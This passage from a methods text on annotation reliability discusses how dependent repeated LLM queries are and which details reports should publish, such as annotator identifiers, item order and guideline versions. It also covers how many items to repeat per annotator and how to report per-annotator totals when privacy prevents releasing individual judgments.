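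Choices made in fresh queries can still be dependent, because all the queries may use the same instructions, which can affect every choice just as a shared guideline affects every annotator. Repeated queries can also add less information than they appear to. Jahan and colleagues asked each model about every comparison three times and took the majority answer, but they used a setting that makes answers nearly deterministic, so three matching answers are closer to one judgment than to three.

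### What a report should include

Readers can check most of these problems if researchers publish a few details with each judgment:

| Detail | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Anonymous annotator identifier | Cluster by person and see whether a few people dominate the data |
| Prompt and response identifiers | Find shared items, count annotators per item and cluster by prompt |
| Listing order, session and time | Test for order effects, drift and memory |
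| Guideline version and vendor | Compare results under different instructions |
| Reason for any exclusion | Check whether filtering created the agreement |

Ghafouri and colleagues list similar requirements for datasets, including repeated items, reworded items and random order. They mention annotator data only for detecting different interpretations of a question, but readers also need annotator identifiers to tell whether the same person gave both answers to a repeated item.

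For routine projects, they recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items in between. Twenty repeats are too few for decisions about individuals. Flagging everyone who matches on 13 or fewer of the 20 (65%) would flag about 9% of annotators whose true agreement rate is 80%. In their cost example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. This measures those five people fairly well, but five is too few to estimate precisely how consistent annotators are in general.

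Researchers who cannot release individual judgments for privacy reasons can publish totals for each annotator. In a retest, these totals are the number of repeated comparisons and the number of matches. With ten returning participants, readers need only ten pairs of numbers to calculate a clustered interval.
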